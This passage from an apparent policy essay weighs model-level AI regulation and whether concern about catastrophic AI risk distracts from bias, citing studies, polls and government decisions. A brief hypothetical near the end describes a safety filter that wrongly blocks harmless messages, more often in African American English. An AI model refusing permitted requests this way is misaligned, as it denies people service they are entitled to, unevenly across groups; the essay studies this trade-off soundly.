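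The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and the experts who drafted it gave discrimination less weight over time. The first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) recounts that the second draft moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider, which critics saw as making it optional. The final code of July 2025 dropped that list. Companies that sign the code must always assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, hacking and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether other risks are systemic, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code doesn't single out discrimination. Torchio and Goodger want the next revision to add discrimination.

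### Dangers that exist before any use

The best argument for regulating models directly is that rules for particular uses can miss some dangers. Someone planning a biological attack won't declare it as a high-risk use. A developer can't recall a model once it has released it for anyone to download. A model might also do damage inside the company that trained it, before it has any customers. For harms on this scale, punishment or compensation after the event is little help.

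Wang and colleagues accept this argument within limits. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties if regulating uses is impractical, if the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They treat engineered pandemics as a possible case, but they also point to barriers outside the model. An attacker still needs biological materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can screen orders for materials and license researchers. The trial in which AI gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work suggests that these barriers still mattered with the models of 2025.

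California's first attempt at a model-level law, SB 1047, would have required developers to assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm. Wang and colleagues object that nobody can judge this from the model alone, because the harm also depends on users and the organizations around them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for related reasons, including that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

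SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires less. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Like New York City's hiring law, it requires disclosure and sets no pass mark. But it largely avoids null compliance, because it applies to developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations, a shallow threshold but an easy one to check. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess risks from using models internally. Torchio and Goodger criticize the European code on both points, because the final text dropped its whistleblower protections and requires full reports only when a company releases a model.

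The objection that model-level rules are shallow is stronger against a rule meant to cover every harm than against a rule about one harm. Europe's ban on nudification tools, for example, is quite specific, even though it can also apply to general-purpose image generators that lack adequate safeguards. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest requiring image generators to have filters against such pictures. A test of whether a model helps novices plan dangerous laboratory work also has a clear target, because the evaluator chooses the task and can compare people with and without the model. Such a test can find a danger but can't rule one out, because someone else may still find a way of asking that works.

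In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise lawmakers to identify the harm precisely and then regulate whoever is best placed to prevent it. They warn that rules become less precise further up the supply chain. Their advice suggests regulating the developer for weapons and usually the employer for a biased shortlist. Prejudice against a dialect is harder to assign. All 19 of Törnberg's models had it, so an employer could not have avoided it by choosing another of them, and only a developer can retrain a model. This is a good reason to make developers test for discrimination, as Torchio and Goodger propose, provided that a good result doesn't excuse the employer from testing its own use.

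## Whether attention to new risks takes from old ones

Experts drafting the European code of practice for general-purpose models kept weapons and loss of control on the list of dangers that companies must always assess, but removed discrimination. Many critics think this happens whenever people start to discuss catastrophic risks from AI. They argue that attention, money and talent are limited, so whatever goes to speculative dangers can't be used to help the people AI already harms.

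### The distraction argument and its mirror image

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the distraction argument, which holds that focusing on unlikely but enormous risks postpones justice for marginalized groups until those speculative risks have been dealt with. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make this argument, and in June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee partly agreed. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

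Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, describe how attention to new risks might distract from existing harms. Pownall runs AIAAIC, a public register of AI incidents. They argue that a company can discuss hypothetical dangers without changing anything it sells, but has to answer for a harm it admits to. They add that journalists get more readers by writing about the end of humanity than about biased hiring software, and that some researchers find the distant risks more interesting mathematically. They still want research on long-term risks, as long as it doesn't overshadow urgent problems.

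The opposite concern is that a society busy with bias will be unprepared for something much worse. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risk in public, criticizes the Nature editorial on these grounds. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people, for instance, amounts to 8 million expected deaths. Anyone who dismisses that risk has to show that the chance is far smaller, and calling it speculative doesn't do that. Extinction would also leave nobody to compensate, whereas a court can compensate a wrongly rejected job applicant. The argument's weakness is that its conclusion depends almost entirely on a probability nobody can measure.

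Specialists rank the newer dangers higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 of them in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Over three rounds, they gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, races between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Discrimination was not in the top five. Yet they put the chance of a catastrophe above 5 percent for every risk, even if people take practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the percentages combine very different events. A ranking by severity also doesn't show where another researcher or dollar would do the most good.

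Both arguments depend on the assumption that concern about one danger reduces concern about another. This is a claim about how people and institutions behave, and researchers have tested parts of it.

### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI.

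The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed their ratings of immediate harms. If the distraction argument were right about the public, these changes would be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
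|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, stayed statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the second experiment alone had 27 hypotheses, and even if none of them were true, one or two would probably pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly missed significance after the correction and disappeared in the larger third experiment.

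This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss bias, at least for a few minutes. The participants were members of an online panel who saw five headlines once, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. Rating scales also let people say they are worried about everything, while a legislator with time for one bill or a newspaper editor with one front page has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes put the conclusion modestly, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

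Polls are consistent with the experiments. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys based on random samples and finds more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In one, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reports that 81 percent of respondents in a May poll were at least somewhat concerned about bias, 82 percent about job loss and 86 percent about misinformation. If the survival and bias figures held for the same group of people, at least 54 percent of them would be worried about both. This estimate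 is rough because the polls used different samples and wording, and some people may have taken "bias" to mean a political slant.

In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that job loss was the most common fear in every state. Overall, 64 percent feared it, and 56 percent feared mental dependence on AI, the next most common fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, while talk of jobs, relationships and mental health raises concern. If they are right, people who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about ordinary harms, the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction argument were correct.

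### Research

Most researchers who study AI's dangers belong to one of two communities, AI ethics or AI safety. AI ethics grew out of work on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems, while AI safety grew out of work on controlling very capable systems. Two studies have measured how far apart the communities are.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". When they tested the search on papers they had labeled by hand, it found 91 percent of safety papers and 80 percent of ethics papers, but it also let through about half of the irrelevant ones. They had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They then scored each paper by dividing its safety matches by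 its total matches. A score of 1 counted as pure safety, 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scored 0.75 and was mixed. About 45 percent were pure safety, 46 percent pure ethics and 9 percent mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then looked at who wrote papers with whom and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. Other numbers in the study suggest a smaller gap. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used terms from both lists, though a single word from the other list was enough to qualify. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9 percent of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. That is below the 21.5 percent expected by chance, but above the 15 percent for pairs of ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected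 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the camps. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 percent, so most of that concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no such conferences, so they added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier collection of safety papers. This made 3,555 papers in total. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4, separately, on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as low.

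| Engagement | Combination of ideas | Name | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Disengagement | 95.4% |
| Low | High | Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 |
| High | High | Critical bridging | 59 |
| High | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but the scores behind the 95.4 percent figure can't show whether anyone refused. A paper on errors in facial recognition counts as disengaged if it doesn't discuss runaway AI, even though there is no reason it should. Papers that cite the other field in passing also count as disengaged, and they make up 21 percent of all ethics papers and 34 percent of all safety papers. The researchers' scores agreed only moderately with the language model's at first, and agreement improved after the researchers had read the model's reasons and changed some of their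 own scores.

Fewer than 1 percent of the ethics and safety papers reject the other field's concerns outright, though ethics papers do so about four times as often as safety papers. The dispute is much more prominent in opinion pieces than in research.

Neither study shows that the two fields compete for resources. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on research into AI's harms, all of it on bias. If it moves $3 million to research on loss of control, bias research loses that money. If instead a new donor, who would otherwise have paid for malaria nets, gives $30 million to research on loss of control, bias research loses nothing, although its share of the total falls from 100 to 25 percent. The co-authorship network could look the same in both cases. To find competition, someone would have to track funding and researchers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they did not study funding,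 which may be a main cause of the hostility.

Differences in training could also keep the fields from working together. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers from both communities and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than the others did, and they worked across disciplines less often. A researcher who tests models on benchmarks may have little reason to write a paper with one who interviews rejected tenants, even if both are fully funded.

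### Governments and funders

Britain is the clearest case of a government putting bias aside. It set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. Three of the summit's four discussions of risk dealt with extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its priorities would be chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

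This partly supports the distraction argument, since a public body dropped a subject and said it did so to focus on more serious risks. But fraud and images of child abuse are present harms, not speculative ones. The body moved its focus from bias to crime and national security, and dropped the word "safety" at the same time. Britain's equality regulator also kept its powers over discrimination, whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

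In the United States, AI fairness and AI safety gained and lost government support together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with both discrimination and dangerous models, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That March, Wired reported that a new agreement for scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute had dropped mentions of "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An administration that disliked regulation had cut back both subjects. If fear of catastrophe had been crowding out fairness, fairness should have gained when the government lost interest in safety. The administration's order against disparate impact liability probably did more damage to bias enforcement than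 anything said about extinction, and the reasons stated in it concerned race and merit.

The European code is better evidence for the critics, because its drafters had a single list with limited room. However, they could assume that the AI Act's separate rules for hiring and credit scoring would deal with discrimination. The EU has since delayed those rules.

Funding figures are patchy. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute and offered up to £400,000 for projects to reduce bias in AI systems. The 250-fold difference is strong evidence of the government's priorities, but we can't tell from it whether the government would have spent more on bias without the taskforce. Some private money went to work on present harms instead. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $200,000 in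 2020 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a few months after warnings of extinction were widely reported. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so these decisions may have been under way before the warnings, but they make it unlikely that the warnings caused an immediate collapse in funding.

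### What incident counts miss

It would help to know which harms are most common, and several organizations count them. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit and edit reports, most of which come from the press. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that scans news articles automatically. Stanford University's annual AI Index, which uses figures from the AI Incident Database, lists 233 incidents for 2024, 56 percent more than the year before.

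Counts like these depend on somebody noticing a harm and a journalist finding it interesting. Suppose that in one year 1,000 hiring tools discriminate and 100 chatbots do something shocking. If reporters report on 1 percent of the hiring tools and 80 percent of the chatbots, a database will contain 10 cases of discrimination and 80 chatbot scandals. Discrimination will seem to be one-eighth as common as the scandals, even though it is ten times as common.

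The admissions program at St George's is a real example of a harm that a newspaper search can miss. No single applicant could see the pattern of bias, so a search of newspapers from 1985, the year before an insider reported it, would have found nothing about it. By contrast, anyone on X could see the pictures Grok posted.

Incident totals also don't measure the scale of harm. A database may give one entry to a program that falsely accused thousands of people of fraud and one to a chatbot that insulted a single user. Totals rise when more journalists cover AI, whether or not AI does more damage. If the distraction argument were true and reporters lost interest in bias, the count of biased systems would fall while the bias continued. Totals for each type of harm therefore can't settle which type deserves more attention. Audits like the one that exposed the health-spending score are a better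 guide to discrimination that goes unreported, but they cover only systems that someone chose to test and could get records for.

### The case for bridging

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the two fields work together on particular problems while continuing to disagree about the rest. Both fields, for example, doubt that benchmarks measure what they are supposed to measure, so they could develop common standards of evidence. Both also worry about many systems failing at once, though only six of the papers that deal seriously with the other field discuss this. Safety researchers worry about agents that collude or fail together, while ethics researchers' concerns include a job applicant being rejected by every employer because they all use the same model.

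Roytburg and Miller's most practical suggestion is to study how one field's safeguards affect the other's concerns. Suppose a company builds a filter to stop its chatbot from helping people plan violence. The filter blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests, but it also blocks 2 percent of harmless messages in standard English and 6 percent of those in African American English. It would pass a safety test that counted only missed threats, while a fairness test that measured only the gap between dialects might lead the company to switch it off. A team that measured both could look for a filter with a smaller gap and nearly the same protection. This is why Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks that require a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups fairly. If bias and misalignment often have the same cause, as some researchers argue, such tests might also reveal faults that neither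 field would find alone.

The 59 bridging papers, which try to combine the fields, mostly concern values and governance. None of them works on making models robust against attack, compared with 20 percent of disengaged papers. Nearly half of the bridging papers mention discrimination and similar harms as a risk. Even so, bridging papers seem less likely than other papers to offer methods for reducing unfairness, although that difference could be due to chance.

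Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their proposal focuses on shared problems and leaves out the political and moral beliefs that divide the two communities, as well as lobbying and private funding. They also note that the papers they reviewed don't capture arguments on social media and online forums, where much of the dispute takes place. They accept that some aims may be incompatible, in which case bridging the divide could weaken useful regulation and open confrontation might work better. A regulator with one vacancy may have to choose between a specialist in hiring discrimination and one in biological weapons, and a shared benchmark won't make that choice easier.
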